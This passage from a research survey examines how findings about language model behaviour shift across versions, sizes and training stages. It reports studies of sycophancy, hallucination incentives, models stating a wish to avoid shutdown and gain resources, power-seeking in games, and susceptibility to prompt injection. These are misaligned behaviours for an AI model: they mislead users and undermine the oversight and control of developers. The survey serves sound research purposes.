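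In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which developers don't repeat because it is so expensive, and its behavior from fine-tuning, which is much cheaper and done regularly. If so, findings about dispositions should go out of date sooner than findings about abilities, as long as the base model stays the same. The table partly supports this. GPT-4's score on the medical exam moved by less than 5 points, while the share of opinion survey questions it answered fell by 74 points. But a test score always depends on both ability and disposition, as the prime number results show.

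ChatGPT's performance also fluctuated in 2023 rather than declining steadily. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked its scores over several months. On a test of recognizing emotions in text, ChatGPT scored 24.9% in June, 28.9% in July and 25.1% in September.

### Repeats from 2025 and 2026

Advice about prompts also seems to go out of date. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) partly replicated a 2025 study of how prompts affect the code that models write. It tested five kinds of prompt, from a bare request to one with examples of both right and wrong reasoning, on 218 Python tasks, comparing an older and a newer model from each of three families.

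The newer GPT model gained little from elaborate prompts and sometimes did worse with them. The newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from examples. In the Mistral family, examples of right and wrong reasoning still helped, but asking for step-by-step thinking helped less than before. However, the two Mistral models have 7 billion and 123 billion weights, so size could explain the difference. The results suggest that a prompting technique can become useless in one family while it still works in another, so advice based on one family may not hold for language models in general.

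Researchers have also repeated tests of models' dispositions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. The provider can update the model behind a name without changing the name, so the name doesn't show whether both tests used the same weights. Naser, also in 2026, traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models.

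Changes of this kind can affect research that isn't about language models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera discuss work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who used models to label political texts and repeated the same tasks over several months and with different versions. The labels varied enough to change the estimates and statistical significance of analyses that used them. A locally installed Llama model, whose weights could not change, varied less from run to run than human coders did.

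### Which findings last

Rankings seem to be the findings most likely to change between versions. Over the three months Chen and colleagues studied, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 swapped ranks on five of the eight tasks. One of these swaps may be chance, since by June the two models' scores on 100 sensitive questions differed by only 3. GPT-4 kept its lead on the medical exam, the visual puzzles and the code, although the share of its code that worked as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

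The size of an effect can change just as quickly. On the prime number questions, asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy by 24 points in March but made almost no difference in June. The same request slightly lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy in March and raised it by 16 points in June. An effect that changes direction also changes in size, so its direction must last at least as long as its exact size, but the repeated studies don't show how much longer. Examples in the prompt helped both Qwen models, but elaborate prompts sometimes made the newer GPT model perform worse, and the relation between model size and intuitive errors reversed within a single series of releases.

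Iacono proposes that claims about accuracy, rankings and refusals go out of date fastest. He suggests that kinds of error may persist even when scores change, and that findings about people, such as how far students trust a chatbot, often last longer. He offers this as an aid for reporting research and has not tested it. The puzzle results match his proposal only loosely. The characteristic error disappeared from GPT-4's answers to the mathematical puzzles, but Hagendorff and Fabi found that the model still accepted the false assumption in 8% of trick questions such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?"

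None of these studies measured what share of published behavioral findings still hold one or more model generations later. Iacono uses "half-lives" as a metaphor and doesn't estimate a rate of decay. The few repeated studies aren't enough to estimate this share, because the researchers chose which findings to repeat and may have preferred those they expected to change. A proper estimate would need a random sample of published findings and a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as holding. Researchers would also have to rerun each study on the old version, because otherwise a failed repeat might only mean that the original result was a fluke. They can't do this for models that have been withdrawn.

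### Fixes that follow publication

Publishing some findings may make them outdated. A developer that reads that its model fails a certain test can train the next version on similar questions. The finding then no longer holds for the new version, even if the underlying weakness remains in situations nobody has tested.

This could have happened with the puzzles. Other researchers had already tried the three original puzzles on GPT-3, so OpenAI could have known about the errors. Hagendorff and Fabi think it unlikely that OpenAI trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 on these tests in particular, and more likely that it trained them in step-by-step reasoning generally. But their experiment shows that narrow practice could have produced a similar score. With 45 solved examples in the prompt, davinci-003 answered 77.5% of the puzzles and trick questions correctly, close to ChatGPT's 79.5%. We therefore can't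 tell from the scores which explanation is right, and OpenAI has not published the details that could settle the question.

Developers respond to public criticism. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them. GPT-4 also answered a smaller share of sensitive questions over time, such as how to make money by breaking the law. A developer would want that change, but it may not have been a response to any particular study.

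To detect narrow fixes, researchers could keep some test questions private and write others that test for the same mistake in an unfamiliar form. A model that passes the published kind of question but fails the new kind was probably trained on questions like the published ones. Changing only the wording, as Hagendorff and colleagues did, guards against memorized answers but not against training on puzzles of the same type.

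When a newer version of a model fixes a failure, claims about the old version go out of date, but the fix could be useful evidence about training. If a developer disclosed that it had added solved puzzles to the training data and changed nothing else, comparing the two versions would test the effect of that data. Commercial releases rarely allow this, so repeating a study on a new version can show that a finding no longer holds, but not why. Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B offer a better comparison. If a disposition differed between them, the newer model's longer reinforcement learning would be the first explanation to check.

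## Deriving behavior from the objective and the data

Some researchers derive a behavior from what a training stage rewards and then check whether models behave that way, rather than waiting to see which findings hold on new versions. If the derivation is right, the prediction should hold across versions as long as developers keep the part of training it depends on. Three such theories deal with mistakes on simple puzzles, invented facts and sycophancy.

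### Probable answers are easier

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, borrow from cognitive science the method of asking what problem a system developed to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. A language model's problem is to predict the next word of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better on tasks that are common in such text and on questions whose answer is a probable piece of text. They expected this even where a simple rule gives the answer and probability should make no difference.

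Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". To decode a message, a model has to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

Here P(input | output) measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and P(output) is how probable the sentence is as ordinary text. Only one sentence fits the message exactly, so a perfect decoder could ignore P(output). But a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives some weight to sentences that almost fit, so P(output) can determine which sentence it produces.

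Suppose the message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and a network assigns a fit of 0.9 to this sentence and 0.01 to the same sentence ending in "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" in that position, multiplying fit by relative probability gives 0.9 for "owl" and 10 for "own", so the network outputs the wrong sentence. GPT-4 made this mistake. McCoy and colleagues claim only that networks should behave as if they calculated the two terms separately, not that they actually do.

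In "Embers of Autoregression", McCoy et al. tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. To vary how probable the correct output was, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, and shuffled the altered sentences. On a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which people use online to hide spoilers, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When the task was to put the words of a reversed sentence back in order, its accuracy was 97% for the original sentences and 53% for the shuffled ones. The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences and 11% of improbable ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

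How common the task was had an even larger effect. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in Internet text, and GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages at each of them, but less than 3% at the other 22 shifts. It scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, so the difficulty of counting letters can't explain the pattern. With a shift of 10, it sometimes answered with a famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The theory predicts this kind of error, because a model that has barely learned a cipher relies mostly on P(output).

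GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. Sorting numbers provides a control, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, which suggests that the gap for words doesn't arise simply because reversing an order is harder.

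GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in C4, the public collection of web text that McCoy and colleagues used to count ciphers. They suggest that OpenAI's training data may have contained a different mix of documents. That is possible, but as long as the data are secret, almost any mismatch could be explained away in the same way. The experiments also varied the questions and not the training. They show that the models' accuracy depends on probability, but the Bayesian argument would apply to any imperfect system that had learned the statistics of text, whatever its exact objective. To show that the training data cause the effect, someone would have to change how often a cipher appears in those data.

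### The same puzzles on reasoning models

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering, which made it a harder test of the theory. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the preview version some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more thinking tokens, the hidden text in which it reasons, when the answer was improbable.

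At first, o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. Scores that high leave no room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 again sorted better into alphabetical order than into reverse. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12 when the sentences were less probable. It used far more thinking tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right.

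The effect kept the same direction after a major change in training, but it shrank on many tasks. McCoy and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning training and the remaining effect to next-word prediction, which o1 probably also went through. Their theory doesn't specify how strong each influence should be, so it could have fit almost any mixture. Only a model that made errors but showed no sign of the effect would have been clear evidence against the theory.

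The evidence from 2025 is more anecdotal. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly but frequently questioned its answer because it "does not make sense in English". The model failed to encode a text, where the correct output always looks like gibberish. *CipherBank* (2025) found that R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made many errors on names when decrypting two of the harder ciphers. This also fits the theory, because names are hard to guess from context. One of the wrong answers it lists is a stock address, "123 Main St", with the phone number 555-1234. But these studies didn't compare probable and improbable answers under otherwise equal conditions. If a newer model solves every cipher, repeating that comparison properly will require harder ciphers or a count of thinking tokens.

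### Falsehoods from error-free text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive another kind of error from pretraining, the plausible falsehoods called hallucinations. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if the training text contained no false statements.

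The claim that pretraining leads to errors requires proof, because a model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only reciting its training text. But pretraining optimizes a model to match the whole distribution of text, and both kinds of model match it badly.

The proof compares generating statements with classifying them. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. In an imaginary test, half the examples come from the training text and half are errors chosen at random, and the task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

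error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and the share of the training text made up of those same statements. A weather forecaster is similarly miscalibrated if it rains more or less often than the forecasts imply. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because, if the two shares differed, raising or lowering the probabilities of those statements would reduce the loss. OpenAI's measurements show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

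For example, if one person's birthday never appears in the training text and "I don't know" is not an allowed answer, there is one valid date and 364 errors. A well-calibrated model can only give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so its error rate is one half. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

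To apply this to a whole population, we need to know how often questions will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the birthdays that appear only once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, then about 20% of further statements will concern people whose birthday hasn't appeared at all. A model may well memorize a birthday it saw once, and most of the predicted errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw.

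For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove, with at least 99% probability, that

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples and *s* is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer. Suppose the text contains 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people mentioned once. The two middle terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model would answer at least 18.0% of questions wrongly if people asked about birthdays in the same proportions as the text. With only 1 million statements and the same 20% share, the bound falls to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable algorithm can produce a calibrated model that does little worse than *s*, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the larger case.

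A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about every unseen person. It would then abstain on about a fifth of the questions that the text answers, so δ would be about 20 points and the bound would fall to zero. The theorem therefore allows for models that never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, that answers "I don't know" to everything else. They show that a model which fits its training text well will make errors of this kind.

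The same inequality also covers errors not caused by missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. They attribute the error to a poor model, because DeepSeek-R1 can solve the problem by spelling out the word. The derivation applies to any model that developers fit to the distribution of text, regardless of its architecture or whether it predicts one word at a time.

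### Objections to the bound

Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which showed that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the probability of the facts missing from its training text. *Innovation* (2026) criticizes this version because the error in the approximation grows with the size of the corpus, *n*. The bound becomes vacuous once *n* exceeds |*U*|/*K* − 1, where *U* is the set of statements not in the text and *K* comes from the assumption that facts are sparse. Kalai and Vempala could remove the dependence on *n* only by adding an assumption about how probabilities are distributed.

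The objection doesn't apply directly to the 2025 theorem, whose correction for sample size shrinks as the data grow. But that theorem relies on the strong assumption that the correct answer to each question is random and independent of all the others. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a person's native language is often easy to guess from their country, so counting facts that appear once would overstate the errors. The general inequality still holds in such cases, but getting a number from it requires measuring how well the model classifies.

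Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. They count a biography with one wrong date as an error, the same as one that is entirely false. Their categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers and can't handle questions whose meaning depends on something the user didn't mention.

### Grading that rewards guesses

The bound applies to base models, and post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues say that preference training does reduce some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions. They argue that others persist largely because of how researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no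 credit for "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −1.8, and one with an 80% chance has 0.2.

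The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that benchmarks cause hallucinations. A benchmark score affects a model only if developers train for it or use it to choose between models. Kalai and colleagues support the causal claim with a survey of benchmarks rather than a training experiment. The argument seems stronger for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. If the program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, training rewards guessing even if developers ignore benchmarks. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a checkpoint, one with a penalty for wrong answers.

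### When preference training raises agreement

The claim about training in the example of the chat model K was that preference training raises agreement when the ratings favor agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what "favor agreement" has to mean for such a claim to be true.

They start with a model that gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability π₀(*y*|*x*). The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*(*x*, *y*), and a number β sets how hard RLHF pushes for high scores against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the optimization were perfect, the trained model would be

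π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

Now consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let *A* be 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Agreement rises exactly when the covariance of *A* and the weight e^(β*r*) is positive under the starting model. In words, agreeing answers must have a higher average weight than correcting answers. When β is small, this simplifies to a higher average reward. For a single prompt, the change in the probability of agreement is

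*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*,

where *p* is the starting probability of agreement, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers.

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the starting model agrees 40% of the time. Agreeing answers get a reward of 1 and corrections get 0.5. With β = 1, the weights are e¹ = 2.72 and e^0.5 = 1.65. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 for agreement and 0.6 × 1.65 = 0.99 for correction, so agreement rises to 1.09/2.08, or 52%. With β = 2, it rises to 64%. If the starting model almost always corrected the user, agreeing only 1% of the time, agreement would rise to just 1.6% at β = 1, because training would have little agreement to amplify.

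When training optimizes strongly for reward, a behavior with a lower average reward can still become more common. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0.5 and the tenth, perhaps an especially charming one, gets 4. Agreeing answers then average only 0.85. Agreement falls slightly with β = 0.1, from 40% to 39.8%, but rises to 63% with β = 1 because the few charming answers gain so much weight.

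Shapira and colleagues also show that the feature of raters' choices that matters under weak optimization is their average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one. The average covers every such pair of answers and gives more weight to answers the starting model produces more often. If the average is positive and the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones.

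Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, optimizing on their ratings may not increase it. Suppose all agreeing answers are equally good, and raters prefer them 60% of the time over 90% of the corrections. The other 10% of corrections are so good that raters prefer agreement over them only 2% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 3.89, or about −0.02. Weak optimization on these ratings would slightly reduce agreement. The claim about K therefore needs a more exact condition than "raters usually prefer agreement".

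### Testing the condition

To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%.

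They then sampled several answers to each prompt from a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the chosen answer more likely to agree on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less likely on the others. This supports the theory, but choosing answers with a reward that favors agreement was almost certain to produce more agreement. The test is somewhat more informative because they had measured the scores on answers from a different model. They also found more agreement in a model after RLHF than before it, but that comparison doesn't show that the raters' bias was the cause.

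Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited rating data and perfect optimization, neither of which real training has. They also leave open why raters would favor agreement. Raters may find it more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, in the second case, models trained on ratings from people who wrote the prompts should be more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent raters. This would be a good conjecture to test by varying who does the rating.

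The equations also give the smallest correction that would stop training from raising agreement, which is a penalty on answers that agree with false claims. In the first Sydney example, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the difference in reward and returns agreement to 40%. To apply the penalty, developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

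### What each prediction requires

A researcher can use McCoy and colleagues' theory while knowing very little about how a particular model was trained. They need to know only that the model spent a long time predicting Internet text, and roughly which words and tasks are common, which they can learn from public collections. Outsiders can therefore make predictions about closed models, as McCoy and colleagues did for GPT-4 and o1. But they can predict only that some puzzles will be harder than others, not how much harder or how much a new training stage will help.

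Calculating the hallucination bound requires counting how often each fact appears in the training data. Anyone could do this for a model suite with open training data. For a closed model, outsiders can still predict more errors on rarely mentioned facts, but they can't calculate the bound. The bound also describes the base model, and an assistant that has learned to abstain may make far fewer errors.

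Shapira and colleagues can calculate how preference training changes a model's behavior on each prompt, assuming perfect optimization, if they have the reward, the strength of optimization and a way to sample from the model that enters preference training. Companies rarely release all three. The calculation doesn't require any knowledge of the architecture or the pretraining data. Without the reward, however, they can't predict even the direction of the change, since the reward favored agreement on some prompts and correction on others. Their equation applies to sycophancy and to any other behavior that a researcher can detect in an answer, such as flattery or excessive length. But it treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so it doesn't predict how training on mathematics will affect a conversation with a user who is wrong about a fact.

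## Comparing models of different size

If a model behaves in some way because it imitates its training text, models that imitate the text better should show that behavior more. Larger models generally fit their text more closely, so researchers can test this prediction by comparing models of different size. Ideally, they train the models in the same way, varying only the number of weights, and measure the same behavior in each. In a related design, they keep the size fixed and vary the number of preference training steps.

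Comparing models of different sizes within one family gives better evidence about the effect of size than comparing a mix of released models, because different developers also use different data and post-training. For example, one developer's models with 1 and 8 billion weights might agree with mistaken users 30% and 20% of the time, while another's models with 30 and 70 billion weights might do so 50% and 40% of the time. Agreement would fall with size within each family but seem to rise with size when all four models were compared together.

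Differences between model families can be as large as differences between sizes. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how faithfully the written reasoning of 12 models reflected what had influenced their answers. Size explained only about 7% of the variation, and two models with 32 billion weights, QwQ-32B and Olmo 3.1 Think, differed by 24.7 percentage points. Comparisons within a family can also be misleading. Olmo 3 Think 7B scored 56.9% and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 81.0%, but size may not be responsible for the gap because the larger model came from a later release with longer reinforcement learning.

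### Tests written by language models

The best-known study of this kind is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), which came largely from Anthropic. Writing test questions by hand is slow, so the team had language models write them. For many traits, a model wrote statements that someone with the trait would accept or reject, and the team used a model to discard poor ones. The team produced 154 sets of questions this way. Paid workers who checked samples agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

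*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes sycophancy tests on models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, trained with between zero and 1,000 steps of RLHF. In these tests, an invented user gave a short biography that revealed their views, then asked a multiple-choice question, such as whether most recent research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. Larger models more often gave the user's preferred answer. On questions about philosophy and language research, the largest models matched the user's view more than 90% of the time.

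Larger models more often said they wanted to acquire resources and keep their current goals. Models trained with more RLHF expressed stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration, and a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. More RLHF made little difference to sycophancy, which was already present in the base models. Researchers have since disputed how general the sycophancy result is, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) suggests that base models defer to a claim in the prompt but rarely drop an answer when a user objects.

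### Stated wishes and actions

Most of these questions require a model to describe itself. When a base model picks "yes" in answer to whether it wants more computing power, it is predicting how the text would continue, and its training text includes many stories about ambitious machines. The answer doesn't show that the model would try to obtain computing power if it were running a company's servers.

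A small model that barely understands a yes-or-no question will answer "yes" about half the time. A larger model that understands it will answer more consistently, so its share of "yes" answers will move away from 50%. A rise from 50% to 80% could mean that the wish the question asks about is stronger in larger models, or that the small models would have answered the same way if they had understood the question.

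Researchers can check a model's stated wishes against its behavior. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes two tests. In one, a model answers multiple-choice questions about power with no task to complete. In the other, it acts as an agent and might seek power to complete its task. A model could score high on one test and low on the other.

Newer results on stated preferences also depend on the kind of power described in the questions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred how much models valued various outcomes and compared this with how much power each outcome would give them. Preference for power without coercion was moderately high and showed no trend with scale. Larger models tended to have a strong preference against coercive power, though some capable models still favored it. The paper measured scale by accuracy on a knowledge test,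 and its models differed in many ways besides size, so these results neither confirm nor refute the 2022 trend for resources.

### Popular misconceptions

A trend across model sizes is easier to interpret when the test has correct answers. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate web text should learn the misconceptions too, and that a larger model should learn them better. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied, in part, that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

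"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested four families of models and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged accuracy, with 58% of its answers truthful, compared with 94% for a person.

Two features of the test could have artificially produced the trend of larger models doing worse. First, Lin and colleagues had dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which counts against that model. But GPT-Neo/J, whose answers were not used to select questions, showed a similar trend. Second, the scoring counted "No comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful, which favors small models that say little. But larger models also did worse when they had to assign probabilities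 to fixed true and false answers and could not evade the question, although no model did significantly better than guessing. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions was not the main problem.

*TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods* (2021) found that larger models generally gave less truthful answers to its questions, and considered it unlikely that making GPT-3 five times larger would improve its score much. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found the opposite trend among later models, with accuracy on these questions rising with size in every family tested. The only models that scored below chance had fewer than a billion weights. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, scored 22.4%, while guessing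 would score roughly 26%. Some of the improvement may come from post-training or from the questions circulating online since 2021.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compares 63 base models. Below about 3.5 billion weights, models that reasoned better tended to be less truthful, while above that size they tended to be more truthful. This is a single-author preprint, and the estimated turning point could lie anywhere from 2.9 to 13.4 billion weights. It also changed with the choice of training data. If that is right, the size at which a trend reverses depends on how the models were trained, and researchers can't assume it applies to models trained differently.

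### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The result on misconceptions helped prompt a search for similar cases. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which models do worse as they become larger or train longer. The organizers received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. They also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to guard against questions that exploited the quirks of one model series.

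In one winning task, the model has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models more often ended it with the familiar "fonder". In another, the prompt gives examples of sensible bets that won and foolish bets that lost, followed by a question about a foolish bet that happened to win. Larger models tended to answer that this bet was the right decision, because the outcome had matched the correct answer in every earlier example. McKenzie and colleagues attribute other failures to models imitating people's mistakes or solving an easier task that resembles the real one.

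One of the steepest declines is less informative than it looks, because "yes" was the correct answer to every question and a model could get a perfect score by always saying "yes". The task tested a rule of logic: if John has a pet, then he has a dog; he has no dog; therefore he has no pet. Small models accepted such conclusions nearly every time, and large ones almost never did. The first test of GPT-4 on prime numbers had the same flaw, since a model could get a perfect score by always saying "prime".

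*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion weights and about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose as the models grew, a U-shaped curve, and on one it improved throughout. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the curves for the four inverse-scaling tasks U-shaped or flat.

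Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do a distracting task but not yet the real one. Asked to complete "A beagle is not a type of ___", a small model answers at random and is right half the time. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but doesn't account for the "not", so it chooses "dog" and does worse than chance. A large enough model also accounts for the "not". Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation. On several of the U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest.

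The PaLM models also differed in how much text they trained on. The smallest had 1 billion weights and trained on 40 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the compute that Wei and colleagues report for the largest model implies about 780 billion tokens, nearly 20 times as many. Either difference, in size or in training text, could have contributed to the curve.

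Trends can also reverse as models get larger. One task tested prompt injection, in which text supplied as data contains an instruction that the model should ignore. Performance first improved with scale and then declined. McKenzie and colleagues think larger models became so good at following instructions that they followed the injected ones too.

Reasoning models do better on many of these tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) ran nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, varying how long the models reasoned rather than their size. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning. On other tasks, larger models still sometimes do worse than smaller ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found this on 7.7% of benchmark problems and attributed it to the prompts rather than to a lack of ability. *On the Limits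 of Scale* (2026) found many such cases among models that process images as well as text, tested with their reasoning modes switched off.

### Safety tests that track general capability

Many tests of dispositions rank models in much the same order as tests of mathematics or general knowledge. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far this is true of safety tests. They combined each model's results on about a dozen ability benchmarks into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks to separate the models as much as possible. They then correlated the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Higher safety scores are always better, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to behave worse.

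| Test, for chat models | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Avoiding harm in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% | −31.6% |
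| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Pairs of ability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average, so the tests of moral knowledge and misconceptions add little to what an ability benchmark already measures. Ren and colleagues warn that a developer could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. TruthfulQA scores also correlated with capability in base models, at 69.7%, so post-training alone can't explain why the benchmark's trend reversed.

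The 2022 trend held up on the sycophancy questions from Perez and colleagues. More capable models were more sycophantic, and the trend was almost as strong among base models. The correlation is about as strong as the average one between two ability benchmarks, but sycophancy gets worse as ability improves. In MACHIAVELLI, which records what a model does in a game rather than what it claims to want, more capable models sought power somewhat more, though scores differed little between models.

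Ren and colleagues compared 26 chat models of many designs, so their correlations describe the models released by 2024. The correlations can't separate the effect of size from other things that changed as developers built more capable models, such as the ratings used in preference training.

### Size and factual sycophancy

By 2026, several studies had found that larger models give way to users less often. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. This sycophancy rate fell with size, mostly between 1 and 10 billion weights, and then leveled off. Larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested a different wrong answer. Some of the model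 families were loosely defined; the four Llama 3 sizes, for example, came from three releases.

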